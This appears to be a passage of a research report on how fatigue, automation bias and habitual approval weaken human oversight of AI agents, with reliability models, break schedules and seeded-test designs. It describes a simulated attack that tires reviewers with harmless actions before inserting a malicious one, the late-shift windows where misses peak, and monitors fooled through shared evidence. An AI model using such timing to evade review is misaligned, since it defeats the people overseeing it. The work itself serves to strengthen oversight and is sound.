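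Dissanayake and colleagues also interviewed 12 regular users of AI. One said that after seeing a system do well, "I become mindless", and another watched YouTube while a coding agent worked. Several realised only when something went wrong that they had stopped checking. Passi and Singh's fieldwork also shows why agents are hard to supervise, but neither study measured how detection changed with time on task.

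Companies call the problem "approval fatigue", a term Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* uses for people who stop paying close attention to what they approve. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that the AI search company Perplexity has called it a core vulnerability, and that attackers might deliberately cause it. *Oversight Has a Capacity* models a reviewer who tires with each request, but it assumes this fatigue rather than measuring it in people.

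### Is it really a vigilance decrement?

The term "approval fatigue" can mean a decline over an afternoon or a habit that forms over months. A break might fix the decline, but probably not the habit. People can also miss an agent's errors because they trust it too much or no longer know enough to judge its work.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's suggestion even when it is wrong, and it can affect even the first decision of the day. Tan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids*, examined the related problem of how people notice that a system has become less reliable. Sixty people used an aid that checked phone screens for scratches. The aid was initially 75 or 90 percent accurate, and its accuracy then either stayed the same or fell by 5 or 10 percentage points.

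The fitted model implies that when the aid's accuracy fell by 5 points, a typical person had a 68 percent chance of reporting a problem within 100 trials if the aid began at 75 percent accuracy, and a 55 percent chance if it began at 90 percent. But people also reported nonexistent problems more often with the less accurate aid, 31 percent of the time compared with 9 percent. The more accurate aid seems to have made people need more evidence before reporting a problem, not made them worse at recognising one. The experiment can't show a vigilance decrement because it measured the share of people who had reported a problem by a given trial, which can only rise.

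Habitual approval builds up across sessions. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that new Claude Code users let the agent act without approval prompts in about 20 percent of sessions, and that the share rises as they gain experience. This may be a sensible response to a reliable agent, or a way to avoid tedious prompts. Automatic approval played a part in 80 of the 290 incidents in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*. Those users had stopped reviewing altogether, so their hit rate can't be used to measure the effect of time on task.

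Loss of skill is slower still. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that people who rely on AI gradually lose the abilities they need to supervise it. Skill matters, since Dissanayake and colleagues found that advanced programmers fixed 57 percent of silent defects and beginners 17 percent. But people who often used AI agents did no better or worse than those who rarely did. The study had only 36 participants and did not measure them over time, so this result is only weak evidence against a loss of skill.

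| Cause of missed errors | Pattern over time | Most useful comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Vigilance decrement | Hits fall within a session and at least partly recover after a break | The same reviewers, early and late in a session |
| Automation bias | Present from the first item, and depends on what the AI recommends | Similar items with and without the AI's recommendation |
| Habitual approval | Hits in the first minutes of a session fall over weeks | Normal work and a separate test in which reviewers know to look carefully |
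| Loss of skill | Hits fall over months, even when reviewers try hard | Repeated tests without AI help or time pressure |

Suppose a team seeds test items throughout its reviewers' sessions. In the first week, reviewers catch 80 percent of these at the start of a session and 70 percent at the end. Three months later, they catch 65 percent at the start and 55 percent at the end. The vigilance decrement is still 10 points, but the catch rate at the start of a session has fallen by 15 points, and more frequent breaks would not address that drop.

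To explain that loss, the team could test the reviewers separately on similar entries, with plenty of time. If they catch 80 percent again, they still have the skill but have stopped using it fully at work. If they catch only 65 percent, loss of skill is more likely. The team could also hide the AI's assessment on a random half of the entries to see whether reviewers catch more when they have to form their own view first.

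Approval rates cannot replace such tests. Hyrax points out that Claude Code users reject 39 percent of the agent's plans but only 3 percent of its permission prompts, and infers that they read plans carefully and approve prompts by reflex. That may be true, but users also have many more reasons to reject a plan, such as preferring a different approach, while most commands within an accepted plan are harmless.

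### Does the EU AI Act mention fatigue?

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. According to Mitchell and colleagues' summary of the Act, overseers must be able to watch for anomalies, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the system's outputs, and override or reverse them when necessary. As adopted in 2024, Article 14 does not mention fatigue or time on task, and it sets no limit on how long someone may work without a break.

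The word "effectively" arguably covers fatigue. Faas and colleagues cite an account by Sterz and colleagues in which effective overseers must be in control of their own actions, which they may not be if they are exhausted. But this is an interpretation, and unlike the EU's 20-minute limit for baggage screeners, it doesn't give employers a number to follow.

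## How do existing human reliability methods count time on task?

Article 14 gives employers no number for fatigue, but safety engineers have quantified it for decades using human reliability analysis, a family of methods for estimating how often people make mistakes at work. The analyst starts with a base probability of error for a type of task and adjusts it for conditions such as poor lighting, time pressure or fatigue. The result is the human error probability, the estimated chance that a person fails at a defined task under stated conditions. Engineers combine it with the failure rates of equipment such as pumps and valves to estimate how likely an accident is. For a log reviewer, the most important error is missing a harmful entry, so the human error probability is the miss probability.

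### HEART

Jerry Williams proposed the Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique (HEART) in 1985. Analysts have since used it in nuclear power, rail, aviation, healthcare and offshore engineering, according to Bell and Williams (2016), in *Consolidation of the HEART Human Reliability Assessment Principles*. HEART has nine general types of task, each with a base probability, and 38 conditions that make errors more likely. Each condition has a multiplier, which is the most it should increase the probability. The analyst judges how much of that maximum effect applies:

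human error probability = base probability × [(M₁ − 1) × A₁ + 1] × [(M₂ − 1) × A₂ + 1] × …

Here M is a condition's multiplier and A is the proportion that applies, from 0 to 1.

One condition covers prolonged inactivity and highly repetitive work with a low mental workload, which fairly describes reading hundreds of harmless log entries. The usual printed table gives it a multiplier of 1.1 for the first half-hour and 1.05 for each hour after that.

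Suppose an analyst classes log review as a routine, highly practised and rapid task, which has a base error probability of 0.02. For a two-hour session, the multiplier is 1.1 for the first half-hour times 1.05^1.5 for the remaining hour and a half, or 1.18. If the condition applies in full, the human error probability rises from 0.02 to 0.0237. If the analyst thinks only half of the effect applies, it rises to 0.0218. Adding the hourly increases instead of compounding them gives nearly the same multiplier, 1.175.

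Bell and Williams checked the multipliers against about 25,000 papers and abstracts. Only 180 papers met their standard, which required usable error data, at least ten people per condition and participants who resembled the working population. They revised six conditions and left the other 32 unchanged, including the one for repetitive work. They kept a multiplier if new studies supported it or if nothing new challenged it. They don't specify which was true for repetitive work, so that multiplier may have no new evidence behind it.

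Other parts of HEART have much larger effects. Bell and Williams added a multiplier of 2.4 for working at the worst time of day, around 3 a.m., rather than the best, around 4 p.m. Moving a two-hour session to the middle of the night therefore matters far more than extending it by an hour. Folkard and Lombardi's accident data showed a smaller difference between night and morning shifts, but their figures average over whole shifts.

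### IDHEAS-ECA

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission developed a newer method for assessing events at nuclear plants, the *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment (IDHEAS-ECA)*, and published it in 2022. It divides a task into as many as five functions: detecting information, understanding it, deciding what to do, carrying out the decision and coordinating with other teams. The analyst estimates the chance of failure for each function the task requires, and separately calculates the chance of running out of time.

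The base probability for a function depends on how familiar the situation is, how complete and reliable the information is, and how complex the task is. Seventeen other factors then adjust it:

P = P_base × [1 + (w₁ − 1) + (w₂ − 1) + …] / R

Each weight w is the error rate when a condition is present divided by the error rate when it is absent. R allows for the chance that people notice and correct the mistake, and is 1 unless the analyst has a specific reason to change it.

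These are the weights most relevant to a long review shift:

| Condition | Detection | Understanding | Decision-making |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 30 minutes of demanding work that needs continuous attention | 2.5 | 1.15 | 1.15 |
| More than 4 hours of demanding mental work | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| Sudden rise in workload after a long quiet period | 1.2 | 1.2 | None |
| Disrupted sleep cycle, ill health or other physical stress | 1.25 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
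| Sleep deprivation | 2 | 1.21 | 1.11 |

The base probability of failure is 0.001 for detection that requires sustained attention. After half an hour, the weight of 2.5 raises it to 0.0025. But a log reviewer also has to understand each entry. When a task needs a high level of comprehension, the base probability of failing to understand is 0.01, and the 30-minute weight for understanding raises this only to 0.0115. Since the reviewer can fail in either way, the combined probability rises 27 percent, from about 0.011 to 0.014. The effect of time on task therefore depends heavily on whether the analyst treats review mainly as detection or as comprehension.

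HEART applies its multiplier to inactivity and low workload, while IDHEAS-ECA applies its weight to demanding work. The underload and resource depletion explanations differ in much the same way. Xing, Chang and DeJesus Segarra argue in *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Human Reliability Data (IDHEAS-DATA)* that watching for rare signals looks undemanding but still causes mental fatigue, so an analyst could apply either condition to a review queue.

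#### Where the fatigue weights come from

The weights are based on a database called IDHEAS-DATA. In a draft of its report, Xing and colleagues explain that few of the fatigue data come from nuclear plants, where most studies asked operators how tired they felt. Plants also limit working hours, so severe fatigue is uncommon in their records. The draft relies more on research from the military, aviation and healthcare, and on experiments that tired people out with long tasks, demanding tasks or lack of sleep. Some of the sleep studies are meta-analyses that fitted a straight line to error rates against time awake.

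Xing and colleagues report that detection errors began to rise after 20 minutes of sustained attention and had roughly doubled by 40 minutes. They recommend that methods treat time as a continuous variable. IDHEAS-ECA instead has a single step at 30 minutes, when the weight jumps from 1 to 2.5. An employer using it to plan shifts would find no fatigue effect in a 29-minute session and a large one in a 31-minute session. A straight line between Xing and colleagues' two points would give a weight of 1.5 at 30 minutes.

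Some weights are not based on measured error rates. The NRC uses 1.1 as a placeholder when researchers have described a harmful effect but not measured it, and 1.2 when they have measured it in a form that can't be converted to error rates. The 1.2 for a sudden rise in workload may therefore be a placeholder. A person supervising an AI agent could face such a rise when a quiet run goes wrong.

### THERP and SPAR-H

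Two older methods cover fatigue in less detail. One is the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), which Swain and Guttmann published in 1983. It has separate tables for noticing abnormal readings with and without an alarm. Its nearest equivalent to the vigilance decrement is an adjustment for very low task load, which doubles the error probability however long the person has been watching.

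SPAR-H, a simplified method that Idaho National Laboratory developed for the NRC, treats fatigue as part of fitness for duty. It multiplies the error probability by 1 for normal fitness and by 5 for degraded fitness, which can result from long duty hours. It assumes that an unfit operator is certain to fail. SPAR-H sets no threshold in minutes or hours, so the analyst must decide when ordinary tiredness becomes degraded fitness.

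SPAR-H does have a useful way to stop probabilities from exceeding 1. When at least three conditions make a task harder, the analyst multiplies their effects together to get M and then calculates

P = (P₀ × M) / [P₀ × (M − 1) + 1]

where P₀ is the base probability. This multiplies the odds of an error instead of its probability. With a base probability of 0.001, the two approaches give almost the same answer. With a miss probability of 0.15 and a multiplier of 2.5, ordinary multiplication gives 0.375 and the odds formula gives 0.31. With a multiplier of 7, ordinary multiplication gives the impossible value of 1.05, while the odds formula gives 0.55.

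### Do the adjustments match the measured declines?

The table compares the methods with experiments by expressing each measured decline as an increase in misses. The first two rows apply HEART and the IDHEAS-ECA detection weight to a reviewer who starts by missing 15 percent of harmful entries. The Teichner row applies the average decline Teichner found to the same reviewer.

| Estimate or study | Misses early | Misses late | Late divided by early |
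|---|---|---|---|
| HEART, after two hours | 15% | 17.8% | 1.18 |
| IDHEAS-ECA detection weight, after 30 minutes | 15% | 37.5% | 2.5 |
| Teichner, average laboratory fall | 15% | 25% | 1.67 |
| Meuter and Lacherez, busy airport queue | 6% | 13% | 2.2 |
| Buser and colleagues, airport screening at an average pace | 13% | 15% | 1.15 |
| Backmann and colleagues, Norwegian mammograms | 11.4% | 15.2% | 1.33 |
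| Hyrax, prompts from a coding agent | 83% | 95% | 1.14 |

HEART underestimates the typical laboratory decline. At its rate, the reviewer would have to work about nine hours without a break to lose the ten percentage points that observers in Teichner's pooled studies lost in about 35 minutes. The IDHEAS-ECA weight greatly overestimates the decline, except when compared with the busiest airport sessions.

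Studies of professional inspectors that found no clear decline, such as the hour-long experiment with simulated baggage images in Buser's thesis and the English mammography field trial, are easier to reconcile with HEART. Many such studies would fail to detect a rise in misses from 15 to 17.8 percent. By contrast, if the 2.5 weight applied to airport screeners who initially missed 13 percent of test images, they would miss about a third after half an hour, an increase that even a small study should detect.

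The last row of the table shows why a multiplier for misses can mislead. Late in a session, people answering a coding agent's prompts caught dangerous commands less than a third as often as at the start, but their misses rose by a factor of only 1.14 because they were already missing most of the commands. A rise from 1 to 2 percent misses gives a multiplier of 2, even though the person still catches 98 percent of targets. A multiplier is meaningful only with the starting miss probability, and one derived from rare errors may not apply to a task in which people miss one target in five.

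Signs of fatigue are also an unreliable guide to the size of the adjustment. *Assessing Signal Detection Performance Under Operational Fatigue in Air Traffic Controllers* reports that controllers responded more slowly and had more lapses as their shifts went on, particularly at night, but still missed few signals. A weight based on slow responses would have exaggerated how many they missed.

### What the multipliers leave out

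#### False alarms

A human error probability usually covers one kind of failure, such as not noticing an abnormal reading. Analysts can model false alarms as a separate error, but HEART and IDHEAS-ECA don't link them to misses. If people become less willing to report a problem during a session, they will miss more and raise fewer false alarms. An analyst who applies the same fatigue multiplier to both errors will wrongly predict more false alarms.

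Over 200 cases, the English mammogram readers' total errors fell by nearly a third because they made fewer false alarms, even though they may have missed more cancers. IDHEAS-ECA weights are ratios of error rates, so a weight calculated from total errors alone would be below 1, which would suggest that fatigue made the readers safer.

The two kinds of error also behaved differently in Fysh's face-matching research, which Xing and colleagues cite and which resembles passport control. After 15 to 20 minutes, people made fewer errors on matching faces but about as many on mismatched faces as before. Xing and colleagues suggest that people had shifted attention to the more likely kind of target. Mismatches matter more to a border guard because they are the possible impostors.

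#### Breaks

Neither HEART nor IDHEAS-ECA adjusts for breaks. The recovery factor R in IDHEAS-ECA covers the correction of mistakes, not rest. An analyst can restart the count of time on task after each break, but this assumes that every break fully restores detection.

An employer would then conclude from HEART that rest breaks were barely worth scheduling, and from IDHEAS-ECA that they were essential. Suppose the reviewer who starts with a 15 percent miss rate rests after every half-hour of a two-hour queue. With HEART, restarting the clock after each break lowers the miss rate at the end of the queue from 17.8 to 16.5 percent. With the IDHEAS-ECA detection weight, it lowers the rate from 37.5 to 15 percent, because the reviewer never passes the 30-minute threshold.

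#### Work outside the control room

In a nuclear control room, alarms alert operators to many problems, operators follow written procedures for what to check, and colleagues can notice what one person misses. The lowest base probabilities in IDHEAS-ECA, such as 0.0001 for detection, are for a crew with peer checking and supervision. A person who reviews logs alone has none of these protections, and if they let a harmful entry through, no one may ever look at it again.

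The analyst can adjust for the missing colleagues, but the size of the adjustment depends heavily on which condition they choose. The NRC lists a lack of peer checking under staffing, with a weight of 1.1, and again under work processes, with a weight of 10 for detection. The base probability also depends on the analyst's judgment, because log review fits two descriptions. It is 0.001 if the analyst describes the task as needing sustained attention, and 0.05 if they describe it as an active search with no alarm or instruction pointing to the target.

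The probability of failed detection is 0.0025 with the lower base and only the 30-minute weight, and 0.575 with the higher base, the 30-minute weight and the larger weight for peer checking. This difference is much larger than the disagreement over time on task. An employer who wants to use IDHEAS-ECA for AI oversight should therefore measure the starting miss probability with seeded test items before worrying about the fatigue weight.

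HEART is not specific to nuclear power, and analysts have also used IDHEAS-ECA outside the control room. Franklin, Grasso and Levine (2022), in *Human Reliability Analysis of See-and-Flee Actions*, used IDHEAS-ECA to estimate whether workers would notice a toxic release and escape. They assumed the worker was halfway through a ten-hour shift. Analysts can therefore adapt the method, but noticing a release that forms a visible white cloud is very different from finding one bad entry in a long log.

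### How certain are the weights, and should they add or multiply?

The weight given to the same condition can vary widely between methods, or even between versions of one method. HEART now has a multiplier of 1.2 for each 24 hours of lost sleep, while IDHEAS-ECA has a detection weight of 2 for sleep deprivation. The draft of IDHEAS-DATA reports that errors could be four times as common among people who regularly sleep less than five hours. These figures describe different amounts of sleep loss, but an analyst who has only a tired reviewer's own account of their sleep could justify using any of them.

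Poor scheduling and prioritisation of work had a weight of 1.1 for detection in the tables Franklin and colleagues used. In the NRC's main 2022 report, the weight is 10, which three experts estimated in a formal exercise. The NRC tells analysts to document the uncertainty when they use this value. The same caution makes sense for the fatigue weights, which an analyst could enter as a range.

Even if the individual weights were right, the result would depend on how the analyst combined them. Consider a reviewer who has worked for seven hours, is short of sleep and has been reading for 35 minutes since the last break. The detection weights are 2.5, 1.5 and 2. The IDHEAS-ECA formula starts at 1 and adds the amount by which each weight exceeds 1, which gives 4. HEART's formula multiplies the weights, which gives 7.5.

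Xing and colleagues generally favour adding the effects of separate factors over multiplying them. One analysis they cite compared the two approaches using data from 31 papers. Multiplication tended to overestimate the combined effect, while addition gave results that did not differ significantly from the measured ones. Another analysis, of 23 results, also found that multiplication overestimated the combined effect. A review of noise, heat, sleep loss and other stresses concluded that their combined effect was no greater than the sum of their separate effects.

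But an experiment in the same draft shows that addition can also fail. Pilots misread 7 percent of instrument dials under good light and mild acceleration. Stronger acceleration alone raised this to 15 percent, dim light alone raised it to 20 percent, and the two together raised it to 45 percent. Adding the increases predicts 28 percent, while multiplying the ratios predicts 43 percent. In still dimmer light, the pilots misread 50 percent of dials under mild acceleration and 63 percent under strong acceleration. Here adding predicts 58 percent, while multiplying predicts an impossible 107 percent. A rule that works at one level of difficulty may fail at another, particularly when errors are common.

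The NRC has kept working on both problems. It funded Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) to evaluate the basis for the IDHEAS-ECA formula by reviewing the literature and interviewing the developers of other methods. In April 2024 the NRC published a review of how earlier methods had calculated the effects of working conditions, as part of its *Research Information Letters* series. *IDHEAS Suite for Human Reliability Analysis* (Chang, 2024) describes the methods as still under development. The NRC published the database in January 2025 as *The Integrated Human Event Analysis System*, and released *A Human Error Handbook and Verification of IDHEAS-DATA* that July.

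For the tired reviewer, the choice between adding and multiplying the weights changes the estimated miss probability by a factor of nearly two when errors are rare. When errors are common, both rules can give probabilities above 100 percent. If the reviewer starts by missing 15 percent of harmful entries, adding the weights gives a miss rate of 60 percent and multiplying them gives 112 percent. Applying the multiplied weights to the odds, as in SPAR-H, gives 57 percent, which is possible, but nobody has tested whether it is right for people who review AI systems.

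## How should breaks and shift length enter a reliability estimate for AI oversight?

HEART and IDHEAS-ECA supply fatigue multipliers, but these differ from each other and from most measured declines. A team that oversees AI can instead measure how its reviewers' hit rate changes with time on task, then adjust for breaks, hours at work and when harmful entries appear. In the worked example here, which uses illustrative numbers, a reviewer's hit rate starts at 0.90 and falls towards 0.75 with a time constant of 20 minutes. That 15-point fall is 1.5 times Teichner's laboratory average, so the example makes breaks look more useful than an average decline would.

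### The average over a session

The exponential curve gives the hit rate at one moment, but harmful entries can come up at any time. Averaging the curve over a session of T minutes gives

mean hit rate = p∞ + (p0 − p∞) × (τ/T) × (1 − e^(−T/τ))

The product of the last two factors is the average share of the eventual loss that hasn't happened yet. For a 20-minute session this share is 0.632, so the mean hit rate is 0.75 + 0.15 × 0.632, or 0.845.

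| Session length | Mean misses | Misses at the end of the session |
|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 15.5% | 19.5% |
| 60 minutes | 20.2% | 24.3% |
| 120 minutes | 22.5% | 25.0% |

Cutting sessions from two hours to one saves only 2.3 percentage points, because the reviewer still spends most of the hour performing near their lowest level. Cutting them from one hour to 20 minutes saves another 4.7 points.

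In the 600-entry queue with 12 harmful entries, the reviewer would miss 2.7 of them on average in one two-hour session and 1.9 across six 20-minute sessions. The chance of catching all twelve rises from about 5 percent to 13 percent with the shorter sessions. If a single miss would be a disaster, one reviewer isn't enough on either schedule.

These figures assume that somebody reads every entry. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on governing AI output, states that this is possible only if the number of outputs multiplied by the time per review does not exceed the available reviewer time. If a reviewer with a full queue starts taking a ten-minute break after every 20 minutes of review and nobody covers for them, a third of the entries go unread. The overall miss rate is then 1 − (2/3 × 0.845), or 44 percent, about twice the rate without breaks.

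A backlog can also do harm even when reviewers at least glance at every entry. In the queueing model in *Queue & AI* (2026), each minute spent on one AI output delays everything behind it, so reviewers check fewer outputs closely as the queue grows. A break schedule therefore needs enough staff to keep the queue from growing during breaks.

### What a break restores

The formula above assumes that every session starts at p0. If a break restores only a share r of the lost detection, the next session starts lower. After several sessions of equal length, the loss at the start of each one settles at

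starting loss = (p0 − p∞) × (1 − r)(1 − q)/(1 − (1 − r)q)

where q is e^(−T/τ). With 20-minute sessions and breaks that restore half of the loss, the reviewer misses 15.5 percent of harmful entries in the first session and 18.5 percent in the second, then levels off at about 19.2 percent. That removes just over half of the advantage over a fresh reviewer's two-hour session. If breaks restore 80 percent of the loss, misses level off at 16.8 percent.

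There is little evidence on the value of r. In the English mammography study by Taylor-Phillips and colleagues, breaks reversed about 80 percent of the fall in the recall rate since the start of the day. But the recall rate is not the hit rate, and the breaks ranged from 20 minutes to several hours.

Very short pauses could be an efficient use of staff even if each one restores little. Pausing for 30 seconds every five minutes, as in Jenkins's experiment, takes 10 percent more staff. If each pause restored 30 percent of the loss, the reviewer would miss 16.2 percent of harmful entries. That is nearly as good as the miss rate for 20-minute sessions with full recovery, which need 50 percent more staff. Nobody has measured how much of the loss such pauses restore in review work.

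### Hours on shift

A slower term can represent hours at work. It could multiply the odds of a miss, as SPAR-H does, by a constant for each hour since the shift began. With an illustrative constant of 1.05, the odds are 41 percent higher after seven hours.

| Terms included | 20-minute sessions | 120-minute sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Time on task, full recovery | 15.5% | 22.5% |
| Breaks restore 80% of the loss | 16.8% | 23.0% |
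| As above, in the last two hours of an eight-hour shift | 22% | 30% |

The constant should come from comparing reviewers the same number of minutes after an early break and after a late one, so that the estimate doesn't count time on task twice.

The radiologists' error rate rose more steeply, from 2.5 percent in the first half of a night assignment to 3.7 percent in the second, or roughly 10 percent an hour over an eight-hour shift. But they were also getting sleepier, so a team should estimate night and day shifts separately. *Vigilance Decrement Measurement, Prediction, and Intervention Design in Safety-Critical Environments* found that sleep-related factors helped predict vigilance in healthcare work, and that probabilistic models that follow a person's state over time did well on longer tasks. A team with plenty of data could use such a model instead of a fixed hourly increase.

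### When harmful entries come up

A simple average treats every minute of the session as equally likely to contain a harmful entry. If that isn't true, the team should calculate the miss rate for each part of the session and weight it by the share of harmful entries in that part. In the two-hour example, the reviewer misses 17.2 percent of harmful entries in the first half-hour, then 23.3, 24.6 and 24.9 percent in the next three. If the four half-hours contain 10, 20, 30 and 40 percent of the harmful entries, the weighted average is 23.7 percent.

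The miss rate depends on when the reviewer reads an entry, not when the AI acted, so a team can put the most suspicious entries at the start of each session. If 70 percent of the harmful entries came up in the first half-hour and 10 percent in each of the other three, misses would fall to 19.3 percent without extra staff. But reviewers may learn that late entries are nearly always harmless and read them less carefully.

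An estimate should give the miss rate for the worst period as well as the mean, especially if someone could exploit that period. *Oversight Has a Capacity* simulates an attacker who tires the reviewer with harmless actions before slipping in a malicious one. The attack succeeded 40 percent of the time after 50 harmless actions when the system sent 88 percent of routine actions to the reviewer, but when it sent 26 percent, the attack always failed until there were about 100 harmless actions. The simulation assumes a steep decline in vigilance, but an attacker could exploit a gentler one in the same way. In the worked example with two-hour sessions, the miss rate would average 23 percent but would be 30 percent in the last two hours of the shift.

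### Breaks or a second reviewer?

Working 20 minutes on and ten off takes 1.5 people for every seat. The same staff could instead work two-hour sessions and review half of the entries twice. (This ignores the cost of the breaks between the two-hour sessions.)

A harmful entry that two people review gets through only if both miss it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* gives the probability as the first check's miss rate multiplied by the second check's miss rate on the entries that the first one missed. Call that second rate c. With half of the entries reviewed twice, overall misses are

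22.5% × (1 + c)/2

Second review leads to fewer misses than the 15.5 percent from 20-minute sessions if c is below about 38 percent. If the two reviewers' misses were unrelated, c would be 22.5 percent, the same as the second reviewer's ordinary miss rate, and overall misses would be 13.8 percent. If breaks restore only 80 percent of the lost detection, the threshold rises to 46 percent, so the second reviewer can catch less and still improve on breaks.

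#### Tiring at the same time

Two reviewers who start together also tire together, so their misses are not quite independent. This makes little difference in the two-hour example. If their misses were independent, 5.07 percent of the harmful entries would get past both reviewers, compared with 5.19 percent if they tire together. Having them read the entries in opposite orders would reduce this to 5.01 percent.

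A gain that small would be very hard to detect. Readers may therefore still tire, even though the English trial of opposite reading orders (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2016) found no significant difference.

#### Missing the same things

Shared blind spots matter much more. Suppose neither reviewer can recognise 10 percent of the harmful entries, because both lack the same knowledge, and each still misses 22.5 percent overall. Both then miss the same 11.7 percent, and c is 52 percent, so breaks are the better use of staff. The two options are equally good when the shared blind spot covers between 5 and 6 percent of harmful entries.

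Double reading in practice shows how hard it is to estimate c. *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* (Coolen, Voogd and colleagues, 2018) covers 99,013 Dutch mammograms that two radiologists read separately. The first reader caught 616 cancers and the second caught another 82. A later check of cases that staff had flagged found six more cancers that both readers had missed, and another 162 came to light after a negative screening result.

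If none of those 162 cancers was visible on the mammogram, the second reader missed 6 of the 88 cancers the first had missed, or 7 percent. If all were visible, the second reader missed 168 of 250, or 67 percent. That share would equal the break-even value of 38 percent if about 44 of the 162 were visible. The second reader also added 530 false alarms, or between six and seven for each additional cancer found. Shorter sessions could raise false alarms too, if reviewers report more readily when they are fresh.

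A team can make shared misses less likely by not telling the second reviewer what the first decided. *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* reports that second readers who don't know the first verdict recall more women for further tests and detect more cancers than those who do. It may also help to give the second reviewer different evidence, such as the files an agent changed instead of its log. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a study of automated approval monitors in which every reliable way to fool them relied on a source of evidence the monitors shared.

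The second reviewer could also be an AI model, which would not tire but might share blind spots with the AI it checks. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an AI reviewer looked for errors that researchers had planted in AI-written drafts. It caught 32 percent of the errors when it could look up one item, 48 percent with three lookups and all with nine. The first lookup helped the most, which suggests that a brief second check of many entries may catch more than a thorough check of a few. Each figure comes from only 25 drafts, though, and checking facts in a draft is easier to divide into small steps than judging a long log.

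### Sending people fewer entries

Another way to limit fatigue is to let software decide some cases. In "learning to defer", a system learns which cases to decide itself and which to pass to a person. Most earlier versions assumed that the person's accuracy never changes, but several from 2026 drop that assumption.

Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, simulated people who improve as they warm up and then decline along an S-shaped curve as they handle more cases. Their system accounted for this when deciding whether to pass a case to a person, and it was more accurate than systems that did not. It was still more accurate when they used a decline measured in mammogram readers, whose correct recalls had fallen from 78 to 66 percent over 100 cases. But the simulated people never recover during a session, so the model can't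 show whether a break would work better than passing them fewer cases.

Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, do not assume that accuracy declines along any particular curve. Their system tracks whether the person's recent decisions were correct and sends them fewer cases when their accuracy drops. Some of the simulated declines came from nine people who had labelled images for an earlier project. All nine had passed its attention checks, but their accuracy fell by more than ten percentage points between the first and second halves of the session. The researchers selected these nine because their accuracy had fallen, so the sample doesn't show how common such declines are.

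This approach needs prompt feedback. Someone who labels images can be checked against known answers, but a harmful log entry that a reviewer misses may never be found, so most of the feedback would have to come from seeded test items.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* suggests that sending every action to a person can make a system less safe. Its simulated reviewer's hit rate is perfect for the first 25 actions, then falls by two percentage points with each further action until it reaches 20 percent. The safest policy sends 64 percent of actions to the reviewer and lets through 42 percent of dangerous actions, compared with 57 percent when the reviewer sees everything.

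That conclusion depends heavily on the fall to 20 percent. A reviewer whose hit rate levels off at 75 percent still catches most of the harmful entries they read, and further entries don't lower the rate after that. If the reviewer has enough time to read everything properly, sending them more entries then catches more harm. A team should therefore find out where its reviewers' hit rates level off before withholding entries to protect their attention.

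### Measuring the curve with seeded test items

A team can estimate the curve by planting known harmful entries in the queue, much as airports insert images of weapons into X-rays of bags. For every entry, planted or not, the software should record the reviewer, the minutes since their last break, the hours since their shift began, their recent pace and their decision. The team should plant entries at random times and randomise the order of the others where it can. Otherwise, a run of difficult entries late in the day could look like fatigue.

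False alarms should be recorded in the same way, because hits could fall simply because reviewers have become less willing to flag items. Sterchi and colleagues recommend calculating d_a, which allows for targets of varying difficulty, alongside d′, with the ratio of the two widths set at 0.5. Mitchell and colleagues propose tracking how often people accept an AI's actions as fatigue builds. This requires no planted items, but a rising acceptance rate doesn't show whether the additional actions people accepted were harmful.

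#### Keeping harmful entries rare

Too many test items can make reviewers seem more accurate than they are. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal work of 14 radiologists over nine months. This raised the prevalence of cancer only from about 0.3 to 1 percent, and none of the radiologists reported recognising a planted case. They missed 30 percent of the planted cancers. Six of them later read all 100 cases in a session where half had cancer, and missed 12 percent of the cancers.

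Part of the difference could come from reading in a laboratory instead of a clinic. But a team that tested its reviewers on a batch full of harmful entries could similarly record a miss rate less than half the real one.

A large number of test items also changes how people work. Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, tested whether planted targets use effort better than double review. Students searched for rotated letters in one experiment and fuzzy discs in another, and 4 percent of the real images contained a target. Under one protocol, two people checked every image. Under the other, one person checked each image and planted targets filled the rest of their workload, so they saw targets in 44 percent of images.

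The planted targets led to more hits but also more false alarms, with no convincing gain in sensitivity. In the letter experiment, people took 23 seconds to decide that an image contained no target, compared with 14 under double review. The two protocols therefore involved similar numbers of images but different amounts of time.

Six test items in the 600-entry queue would raise prevalence from 2 to 3 percent, which is a reasonable compromise. Testing takes up reviewers' time, but too little testing can also add to their workload. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (2026) examined a system that could decide transactions automatically only after audits had shown it to be reliable. In one dataset, people had to review 27.0 percent of transactions at an audit rate of 5 percent, 23.2 percent at a rate of 10 percent and 29.5 percent at a rate of 20 percent. The lowest rate produced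 too little evidence for the system to take over more of the work, while the audits themselves kept people busy at the highest rate.

#### How many test items?

A team needs about 199 test items in each time block it compares to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in the hit rate from 90 to 80 percent. This assumes the usual 5 percent significance level and independent results. With six test items in each two-hour queue, a half-hour block contains 1.5 on average, so the team would need about 133 queues. Ten reviewers who each complete two queues a day could finish them in seven working days. Detecting a fall from 90 to 87 percent would take about 1,770 items in each block, or roughly three months.

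The team needs more items if different people supply the early and late results. In the airport study by Buser and colleagues, differences between screeners accounted for 9.9 percent of the variation in hits in the fitted model, and differences between sessions accounted for 3.4 percent. If each reviewer supplies 20 results, and results from the same person have a correlation of 0.05, the team would need 1 + 19 × 0.05, or 1.95, times as many items, about 390 in each block. Comparing the same reviewers early and late in the same sessions avoids most of this problem.

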